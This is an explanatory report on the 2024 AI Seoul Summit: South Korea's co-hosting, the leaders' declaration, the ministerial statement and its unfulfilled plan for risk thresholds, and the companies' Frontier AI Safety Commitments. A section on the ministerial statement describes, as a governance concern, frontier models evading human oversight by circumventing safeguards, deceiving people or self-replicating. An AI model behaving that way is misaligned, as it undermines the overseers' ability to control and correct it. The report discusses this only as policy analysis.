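# South Korea's Co-hosting of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and Its Commitments

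## What was the AI Seoul Summit, and how did South Korea come to co-host it?

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), on 21 and 22 May 2024. Heads of government met by video link on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. The summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Paris in February 2025. Governments made non-binding commitments in a leaders' declaration, a ministerial statement and a plan to connect their AI safety institutes. Sixteen AI companies also made non-binding promises to publish policies on the severe risks of their most capable models.

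### What Bletchley Park left to its successors

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). But the agreement was general. Nam (2024) explained in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that governments had agreed to look for shared risks but had not yet identified them in detail, because the talks were at an early stage and national views differed.

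Other results were more concrete. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and governments backed a panel of scientists to report on what researchers know about AI risk, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the meeting a major diplomatic achievement. He was hardly neutral, since he took part as head of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank whose staff had helped Britain with elements of the summit. His account is more useful on two questions that the closing session left open and that came up again at Seoul: at what level of capability an AI system becomes dangerous, and how to bring China into the discussion.

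### Four terms

Frontier AI is highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as holding a conversation or writing a computer program. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model that qualified as frontier AI in May 2024 does not qualify now.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models, researches their risks and writes guidance. Britain set up its institute with an initial £100 million, and Japan launched one in February 2024.

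A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Its central element is the threshold, the level of risk or capability at which a model becomes intolerable unless the risk is reduced. For example, if a company worries that a future model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its framework would describe how it tests for that ability, what test result would cross the threshold, and which protections must be in place before it releases the model. Governments can also set thresholds. When the Seoul meeting closed, the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that 27 nations would work together on thresholds for severe risks, including models helping people build biological and chemical weapons.

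### How South Korea became co-host

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, named the hosts of the next two AI Safety Summits in her opening remarks at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, according to a Reuters report that The Korea Times carried as *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). South Korea would host first, after six months, and France would follow after a year. Because she announced this at the opening, the British and South Korean governments must have agreed on it before the delegates began their talks, though the exact date of the agreement is not public.

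It is also unclear which government proposed that South Korea co-host, since neither identified the proposer in its announcements from November 2023 to April 2024. The UK government wrote that South Korea "has agreed to co-host a mini virtual summit", and a Korean government spokesperson replied that the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, was delighted. Lee told the delegates that Korea was pleased to co-host (The Korea Times, *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit*, 2023). A week later, after Lee had briefed journalists in Seoul, The Asia Business Daily wrote that Korea had "decided" to co-host (*Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*). Cuéllar credited South Korea and France "for agreeing" to take on the next two meetings. These accounts fit a British request somewhat better than a Korean bid, and Britain was the one with a summit series to hand on. But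 a press office would probably write "agreed" even if Seoul had volunteered.

There was no formal procedure for choosing hosts that might have left written records. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection of hosts as "an ad hoc process" and recommends replacing it with regional rotation and competing bids. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, had advised the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI and helped lead the British preparations for Seoul, so he had inside knowledge.

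On the eve of the summit, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser to President Yoon Suk Yeol, argued that hosting it showed worldwide recognition of Korea's digital policy initiatives and technology companies (*Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, Daum). Yoon had been proposing international norms for digital technology in speeches abroad since 2022, and in September 2023 his government had published a Digital Bill of Rights, a charter of principles that Lee presented at Bletchley Park. Wang's explanation flatters his own government, and although British ministers also praised Korea's record in technology, they did not give it as the reason for the invitation.

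The arrangement also suited a wider effort to strengthen ties between Britain and South Korea. Three weeks after Bletchley Park, Yoon made a state visit to Britain, and on 22 November he and Sunak signed *The Downing Street Accord* (2023), a partnership agreement on matters from naval patrols to offshore wind. It commits the two countries to cooperate on AI governance, "including through co-hosting a mini, virtual Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit". The accord confirmed a plan that was already public. The upcoming visit may have helped make Korea the obvious partner, but this is only a reasonable guess.

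Korea's commitment was modest at first. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) described a teleconference that would review progress since Bletchley Park and discuss the agenda for "the second summit", meaning the French meeting. The Seoul event was a check-in between two full summits and did not yet have a number in the series. Its name varied from the start. On 21 November, the UK government's *Landmark sci-tech deal with the Republic of Korea to boost cooperation* (2023) referred to "the next AI Safety Summit", one day before Sunak and Yoon signed up to a "mini" one. The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held* later traced the Korean name from "mini virtual summit" through "AI Safety Meeting" to "AI Seoul Summit".

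The event's final name, the AI Seoul Summit, became official on 12 April 2024, when both governments announced the dates. The November plan had been for a video conference only, but the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) set out a virtual session for leaders followed by an in-person meeting of digital ministers in Seoul. Neither government explained who had wanted the larger format.

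In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) took the lead and worked with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, while Yoon's office announced the summit and briefed the press. The British counterpart was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose director of AI policy, Imran Shafi, ran the preparations with de Zoete. The work seems to have been hurried towards the end. When the European Commission asked the EU's member states on 8 May for permission to sign the summit texts, it had to combine two steps of the usual procedure because the organisers had told it "only at a late stage" that they wanted documents signed (Council of the European Union, *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign*, 2024).

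### The two sessions and who attended

Yoon and Sunak chaired the leaders' session on the evening of 21 May. It was scheduled from 8:30 to 10 p.m. Korean time, with the theme "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an innovative and inclusive future". Lee and Donelan chaired the ministers' meeting the next afternoon at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. That meeting was scheduled to last three hours and twenty minutes, according to the programme The Asia Business Daily published in *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The Foreign Ministry's AI Global Forum, a separate Korean event, filled the rest of the second day at the same site.

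The hosts kept the leaders' session small. They invited the other members of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, as well as Singapore and Australia, and the heads of the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The invited companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, along with Samsung and the internet company Naver from Korea. They were expected, among other things, to report on how they were keeping the safety promises they had made at Bletchley Park. China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, which followed the practice at Bletchley Park, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Seoul Summit*.

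The second day had a wider guest list. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments, including China, among the main participants, along with the European Commission, the United Nations and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, SK Telecom and China's Tencent. Ministers held one session on strengthening AI safety and another on sustainability and resilience, which covered energy use, jobs and disinformation.

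This was a drop from the 28 countries at Bletchley Park. Three weeks before the summit, Reuters reported that far fewer leaders and ministers would take part, in an article that Daily Sabah carried as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). The Dutch and Canadian governments had declined, the EU's three senior technology officials would not attend, and Brazil was hesitating because it was hosting a G20 event the same week. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, could not fly because of an injury. Canada nevertheless appears on the Japanese list, as does Google DeepMind, which in April had refused to confirm its attendance.

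Reuters gave two explanations. Public debate had moved from the dangers of future AI to copyright, scarce training data and electricity, which made the summit less glamorous. The organisers had also always presented Seoul as a "mini summit" ahead of the next full gathering in France. The second explanation is more convincing because the organisers had described the summit that way since the first announcement, well before any loss of interest could have shown. Attendance supports it too. The leaders' session was about as large as its predecessor, and the drop was among ministers, who had to decide whether one afternoon justified a flight to Seoul. CSIS also judged that lower attendance and slightly thinner news coverage were to be expected of a mini summit. It found more merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda had diluted the focus on safety that set Bletchley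 Park apart from other AI diplomacy.

### The interim scientific report

Four days before the leaders met, the British government published the first report from Bengio's panel, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The report surveys existing research on general-purpose AI. The 75 experts who contributed included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. In a post about the report, Bengio named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, as the model.

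The experts sorted the risks into malicious use (such as fraud and hacking), malfunctions (including bias and loss of human control), and effects on society as a whole (such as lost jobs). They disagreed on the largest question, which was how quickly AI would progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They did agree that every technical method for assessing or reducing the risks had limits.

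The report was mainly a British project, with some Korean involvement. Donelan had commissioned it, and the UK's AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat, but the writers had full control of the content. Kyoung Mu Lee of Seoul National University sat on the advisory panel, and Alice Oh of KAIST, a Korean science university, was a senior adviser. Lee Jong-ho wrote a foreword asking for ways to reduce risk that would suit both developing and developed countries.

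The UK government said in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024) that the findings were timed to inform the discussions in Seoul. They can have had little effect on the wording of the summit's texts, because the Council of the European Union had versions of all three government documents by 13 May, four days before the findings were published, and would accept further changes only if they did not alter the substance of the EU's positions. If the science shaped those texts, it did so earlier and less visibly, through the panel members who had commented on a full draft. Several of them were serving officials, including one from the US Department of Commerce and one from the European Commission.

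### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Sunak had promised a summit every six months. The Seoul summit kept to that schedule, but France moved the next one from late 2024 to 2025. France also renamed it the AI Action Summit and shifted the emphasis towards investment and economic opportunity, a change that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

| Date | Event |
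|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and names South Korea and France as the next hosts |
| 22 November 2023 | Sunak and Yoon sign the Downing Street Accord, which mentions the co-hosting |
| 12 April 2024 | Both governments announce the AI Seoul Summit and its dates |
| 17 May 2024 | Britain publishes the interim scientific report |
| 21 May 2024 | Yoon and Sunak chair the virtual leaders' session |
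| 22 May 2024 | Lee and Donelan chair the ministers' meeting in Seoul |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Bengio's panel presents its full report |

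## What did governments agree to in Seoul?

Governments agreed to two non-binding texts, one at each session. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The next day, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. Most of both texts consists of shared beliefs and support for work already under way. The main exception is a plan in the Ministerial Statement to develop proposals, before the Paris summit, on the point at which the risks of frontier AI become severe. The governments never jointly published any such proposals.

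### The Seoul Declaration

The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) has nine paragraphs, and the three adjectives in its title mark the main change since Bletchley Park. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and wrote that international talks on AI should cover all three. Under inclusivity, they mentioned narrowing the gaps in access to AI between and within countries, and promoting cultural, linguistic and gender diversity. They did not rank the goals or explain what a government should do when they conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a useful product.

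The leaders also wanted "interoperability" between national systems of AI governance. They did not define the word, but it usually means that different countries' rules are compatible enough for a company to follow several of them at once. This is a less ambitious aim than common rules, and it allowed the EU to keep its binding AI Act and the United States to keep its mix of voluntary company pledges and an executive order.

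For companies, the leaders in Seoul first undertook to "continue to focus on" putting into practice the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI, which the G7 had drawn up in 2023. That work continued, and in September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of what companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported under the process. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) summarises the analysis as finding that larger developers tended to have more advanced systems for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks. The Seoul Declaration had little to do with this progress. Every G7 member signed it, but they had started the process themselves, so the only new support came from Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

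The leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. They wrote that they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", which sixteen companies had just made, but used the warmer word "welcome" for the OECD's updated AI principles and for their own annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes. They acknowledged the company commitments without endorsing their content or undertaking to check whether the companies kept them.

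Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said the Declaration mostly repeated what governments had agreed at Bletchley Park. It identified two substantive additions, interoperability and a firmer promise to involve people from outside government. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had signed an open letter calling the Bletchley Park meeting "a missed opportunity", in part because it had left out workers and others directly affected by AI.

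### What the ministers counted as a severe risk

The Ministerial Statement is more specific, especially in paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 on frontier AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced the full text in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI, and an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also acknowledged that governments, companies, civil society and academics all have a role in identifying thresholds. The sentence on frameworks covers only models that are "commercially or publicly available", so, read literally, it leaves out models that a developer keeps for its own staff. The sentences on evaluations and thresholds have no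 such limit.

The same paragraph lists factors that a government might consider when it assesses a model: its capabilities and tendencies, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people might misuse it, and how widely it is used. A government that followed this list could not judge a model by its capabilities alone. A model might count as a severe risk if anyone could download it and remove its safeguards, but not if the developer offered it only through a closely monitored service.

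The first example of a severe risk, in paragraph 1.3, is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. This covers terrorists and other private groups, but not governments' own weapons programmes. Meaningful assistance presumably means more than a person could get from textbooks and a search engine, though the ministers set no baseline. They were referring to the danger "in context and without appropriate mitigations", so an evaluator would need to know what the model could do for such a group with its protections removed.

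Paragraph 1.4 is about models that might evade human oversight by getting round their safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting themselves without explicit human permission. The ministers wrote of a "capability or propensity" to do this, whereas the paragraph on weapons mentions only capability. The difference makes sense because a model's knowledge of biological weapons becomes dangerous when a person asks for it, but a model might deceive its users without being asked to. Evaluators therefore have to find out how often a model behaves this way as well as whether it can. That is difficult to measure, and in the same paragraph the ministers called for more data on models with advanced agentic capabilities, meaning those that can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

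Neither paragraph mentions cyberattacks, though the UK government had named cybersecurity as a particular concern at Bletchley Park. The ministers wrote only that severe risks "could" come from the dangers they listed, so they may not have meant the list to be complete.

### The plan for thresholds

The ministers set out further work on these descriptions in paragraph W3. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to develop "proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

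Identifying thresholds of risk is different from defining dangerous capabilities. A threshold of risk might be a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people, while a dangerous capability might be the ability to guide a biology graduate through every step of making a pathogen. Evaluators can test a model for this capability fairly directly. To apply the threshold, they would also have to estimate how many people would try to use the model this way and how many would succeed.

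The governments' thresholds also differed from the ones the companies had promised. Governments wanted to find the point at which a risk would become severe if nobody reduced it, while companies had agreed to say when a severe risk would become intolerable unless they reduced it.

The ministers' promise to work on risk thresholds was modest. They did not say who would lead the work or pay for it, and they did not promise to adopt the resulting proposals. Nor did they say that all countries should use the same thresholds. But officials soon described the plan in stronger terms. The UK government announced on the same day that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". A British minister then told Parliament that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*. By the summer, the OECD wrote in *Public consultation on risk thresholds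 for advanced AI systems* that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds". Anyone who relied on these summaries would have expected much more from the Paris summit than the ministers had promised.

### Duties, intentions and acknowledgements

The verbs in the two texts fall into three groups.

| Kind of wording | Example | What it requires of a government |
|---|---|---|
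| Duty | Leaders wrote that "we will actively include" a wide range of stakeholders in talks on AI governance | An action, but with no date and no measure of success |
| Intention | Ministers wrote that "we plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds | An attempt, with a target date in this case |
| Acknowledgement | Leaders "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" | Nothing further |

The two texts contain few duties. The word "shall", which treaties normally use for an obligation, appears in neither, and the example in the table is a political promise that no court could enforce. The strongest phrase in the Ministerial Statement is "we are committed", which the ministers used four times, including for AI education and better access to AI resources for small companies and researchers. They never used it in the section on safety, where their firmest verb was "plan". However, the threshold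 plan was the only task for which they set themselves a date, so it is easier to check than the commitments on education.

In the paragraph on weapons, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with existing legal obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. They added nothing to these obligations.

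The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a research organisation, complained in *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* that the Seoul commitments were voluntary and lacked clear regulatory targets and criteria for assessing safety. This criticism is accurate for the Declaration but slightly overstated for the Ministerial Statement, which lists criteria in paragraph 1.2, although the ministers attached no values to them.

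### Who signed, and what China did

The ten countries that endorsed the Declaration were the G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), Australia, Singapore and South Korea. All ten also endorsed the Ministerial Statement, along with 17 others: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The Ministerial Statement, the more specific of the two texts, therefore had broader support, including from several large developing countries.

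Governments could sign without attending. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), contains 20 governments. Eight signatories are not on it, including Kenya and the Netherlands. China is the only listed government that did not sign.

The hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it could not have joined the Declaration. The UK government reported that China engaged in that meeting's discussions on AI safety. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI were also listed as participants. The Independent reported at the time that China had not signed the Ministerial Statement, and the British, Australian and Japanese governments all published lists of signatories that do not include China. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial text, but given those lists, this must be a mistake.

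None of those governments explained why China did not sign. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier and later signed the main texts of the next two summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, so it was not avoiding summit texts in general. The Prime Minister of Canada published the Paris statement with its signatories, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists those for New Delhi.

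| Text | Countries that signed, besides the EU | China | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 | Not invited | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
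| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

China may have declined to sign the Ministerial Statement because it was more intrusive than the Paris and New Delhi texts, since it gave governments a role in promoting outside evaluations of models that companies build in their countries. China may also have been unwilling to sign the second half of a package after the hosts had kept it out of the first, but both explanations are guesses.

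### What happened to the threshold proposals

The OECD's work came closest to the plan. In the summer of 2024 it opened a public consultation on risk thresholds, with the Seoul promises as part of the background. That autumn, it and academic partners surveyed experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part and were asked how far they agreed with 98 statements.

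Most participants thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below them. But they disagreed on how to justify a particular threshold and how many there should be. They also disagreed about thresholds based on the computing power used in training, the only kind for which governments already had numbers. The EU AI Act and a US executive order had placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ computing operations respectively. Some liked these limits because they are easy to measure, while others thought developers could get round them. Participants widely agreed that computing power should not be the only test of whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

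Schuett and colleagues proposed no thresholds and concluded that it was still unclear which ones would be appropriate. They also warned that the survey may have made thresholds look desirable, because it had no direct question about whether they were a good idea. The report came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, though an OECD official had presented the survey in Paris.

As the Paris AI Action Summit approached, civil society groups were still asking governments to start setting risk thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed in *CFG policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris* that governments first agree that international thresholds were needed, and then adopt interim ones in words, which they could improve later. In January 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, also called for concrete thresholds,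 according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an academic paper that itself tries to supply them.

The British AI safety institute and the OECD held a two-hour side event on risk thresholds at a university outside Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the main Paris summit. The programme, in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, mentions the ambition of the 27 countries. Speakers compared AI with older industries such as aviation, where US rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some participants thought that frontier AI was too new and too general for such a number, while others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when it began to discuss thresholds. The organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with a list of open questions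 and a contact email address for people working on them.

The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits and, echoing the Seoul Declaration, wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The newsletter Transformer argued in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that France had ignored the Seoul promises entirely. This is slightly too strong, given the side event, but it is accurate about the official text. Britain, which had led the work on thresholds, did not sign. It complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security.

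Governments moved further from the plan at the New Delhi summit. The declaration does not mention thresholds or severe risks, and on security its signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a shift in the global agenda from AI safety to adoption and development. A month before the summit, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), there was still no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds like those the ministers had wanted.

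Some governments may have set thresholds without publishing them. In a written answer to Parliament, Britain's technology department said it "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities" in risk areas that belong to other departments, which leaves open whether those departments do (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*). A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the AI Security Institute, as Britain's AI safety institute is now called, tests models against "clear red lines" that include self-replication and deception (Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*). These red lines resemble the examples in paragraph 1.4. But W3 called for proposals that other governments could consider, so those governments would have to be able to read them.

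The difficulty of the science only partly explains the failure. Experts lack reliable methods for estimating the risks of AI, but Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic faced the same gaps in knowledge and had all published thresholds of their own by the time of the Paris discussions. Agreement is harder for 27 governments than for a company, which can decide alone and change its mind later. Even so, the governments could have put forward rough proposals in words, as the Centre for Future Generations suggested. The lack of anyone in charge and the French government's preference for other subjects probably mattered more than the science.

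Campaigners have since tried to revive the idea. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations signed at its launch in September 2025, urged governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026 on clear limits on unacceptable risks, the OECD site reported. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a meeting whose participants were still looking for a diplomatic route to such limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), in its account of work on intolerable risks since Seoul, lists the companies' frameworks and campaigns such as the Global Call, but no thresholds that governments had agreed. By early December 2026, governments had not announced the kind of agreement the campaigners wanted.

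Governments have meanwhile acted separately or in pairs. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Paragraph 1.3 of the Ministerial Statement, which China had declined to sign, expresses a similar concern.

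## What did the companies promise?

On 21 May 2024, the day of the leaders' session, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks by the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

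### The signatories

| Country | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

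The first column of names follows the list by country in TechRepublic's *4 Key Takeaways on AI Safety Standards and Regulations* (2024). On 7 February 2025, the British government added four organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) identified the four. The list does not include the Chinese company DeepSeek or Tencent, which took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul.

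Where a company is based matters because the commitments give a role to its "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Two of the original signatories were based in South Korea and none in Britain, unless one counts Google DeepMind, Google's London laboratory.

### The deadline and the freedom to change

The companies promised to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", without giving a date. The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, so the original signatories had nearly nine months. The text makes no allowance for later signatories, so read literally, it gave the four newcomers three days. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, added that companies which already had a framework did not need to write another.

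Each company was supposed to publish a framework to show how it had met the other commitments. But a framework is mainly a plan, so it doesn't show what the company's staff later did. A year after the summit, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) said it was still often unclear whether companies were following their own frameworks.

The companies also kept the right to change their approach to any of the eight commitments as the science developed, as long as they publicly explained the change and their reasons. They need nobody's consent to tighten a threshold, loosen it or drop a whole category of risk. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, according to *Published company policies*, a list kept by METR, a US non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball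 and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version described a worrying level of skill at cyberattacks without setting an exact threshold, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

### Paragraphs I to V: managing the risks

The eight numbered paragraphs come under three "outcomes": companies manage risks (I to V), are accountable for doing so (VI), and are open about it (VII and VIII). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies mostly used "will" for their main tasks and "should" for the details of carrying them out.

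Paragraph I commits companies to assessing the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life cycle. They must do this before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The assessment should cover what the model can do, where and how people will use it, and how well its safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. It should also consider, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators and the company's home government.

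Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety policies of AI companies, regretted in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that the companies had promised nothing about internal deployment. A developer that uses a powerful model for its own AI research could run serious risks before any customer sees it. The criticism is fair, although paragraphs I and IV apply to development as well as deployment. The companies did not define "deploy", so one could argue that use by its own staff does not count.

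Under paragraph II, a company sets thresholds and checks whether a model has crossed one, or how close it is. It should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and respect the international agreements that government has joined. A threshold can be a capability, an estimate of risk, or a combination that also accounts for safeguards and how the company releases the model. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

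The companies did not list the risks that need a threshold. The ministers' statement the next day gave examples, such as help with biological weapons, but a company could set thresholds for different risks and still meet the wording of paragraph II.

Under paragraph III, a company explains how it will choose and apply mitigations, the measures that keep risks within its thresholds. For example, it might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's controls.

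Paragraph IV requires each company to have explicit procedures for a model that reaches a threshold. The company may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if mitigations cannot achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model. This promise is the firmest in the document, and the only one in the eight paragraphs for which the companies used the verb "commit". But the same company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its mitigations are good enough, and it is under commercial pressure at each step. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise a strong pre-commitment, but goes too far in saying that it ensures preventing emergencies comes before commercial pressure.

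In paragraph V, the companies promised to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments, including ways to check that mitigations still work. They also promised to contribute to international standards and the science of risk assessment, and to take both into account. They did not specify an amount or a share of their budgets.

### Paragraphs VI to VIII: accountability and openness

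Under paragraph VI, companies promise to adhere to the first five commitments by setting up internal rules, giving people responsibility for them, providing "sufficient resources" and keeping these arrangements under review. The paragraph does not require an outside auditor, so a company may do all of this with its own staff.

In Paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open about how they carry out the first six commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". For example, publishing the exact questions that got past a model's safeguards might increase risk. The commercial exception is narrower than a general right to secrecy because a company has to weigh its interests against the benefit to society, although the company itself makes that judgment. It should still share the details it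 withholds from the public with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate.

In paragraph VIII, companies promised to explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing their models' risks, whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and whether they follow them. A company can keep this commitment without involving any outsiders if it says so.

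The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. One use qualifies testing before and during training. The other three qualify the involvement of outsiders as evaluators, advisers on thresholds or recipients of confidential details, so the commitments are loosest where others might have checked the companies' work.

### What came from the White House

In the preamble, the companies also affirmed their commitment to "current best practices" and listed eight of them. The list follows, in the same order, the promises the Biden administration obtained in July 2023 and published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

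| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul preamble, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults | Covers misuse, national security and societal risks such as bias | Covers "severe and novel threats" |
| Sharing information | Between companies and governments, on dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards | Names no partners or subjects |
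| Unreleased model weights | Protect them against hackers and insiders | The same |
| Flaws that outsiders find | Encourage reports through bounties, contests or prizes | Encourage reports |
| AI-generated sound and images | Help users to recognise them, through watermarks or records of origin | Help users to recognise them |
| Public reports on models | Capabilities, limits and proper uses, as well as effects on fairness and bias | Capabilities, limits and proper uses |
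| Research on societal risks | Includes discrimination and privacy | Gives no examples |
| Use of AI for great challenges | Includes climate change and cancer | Gives no examples |

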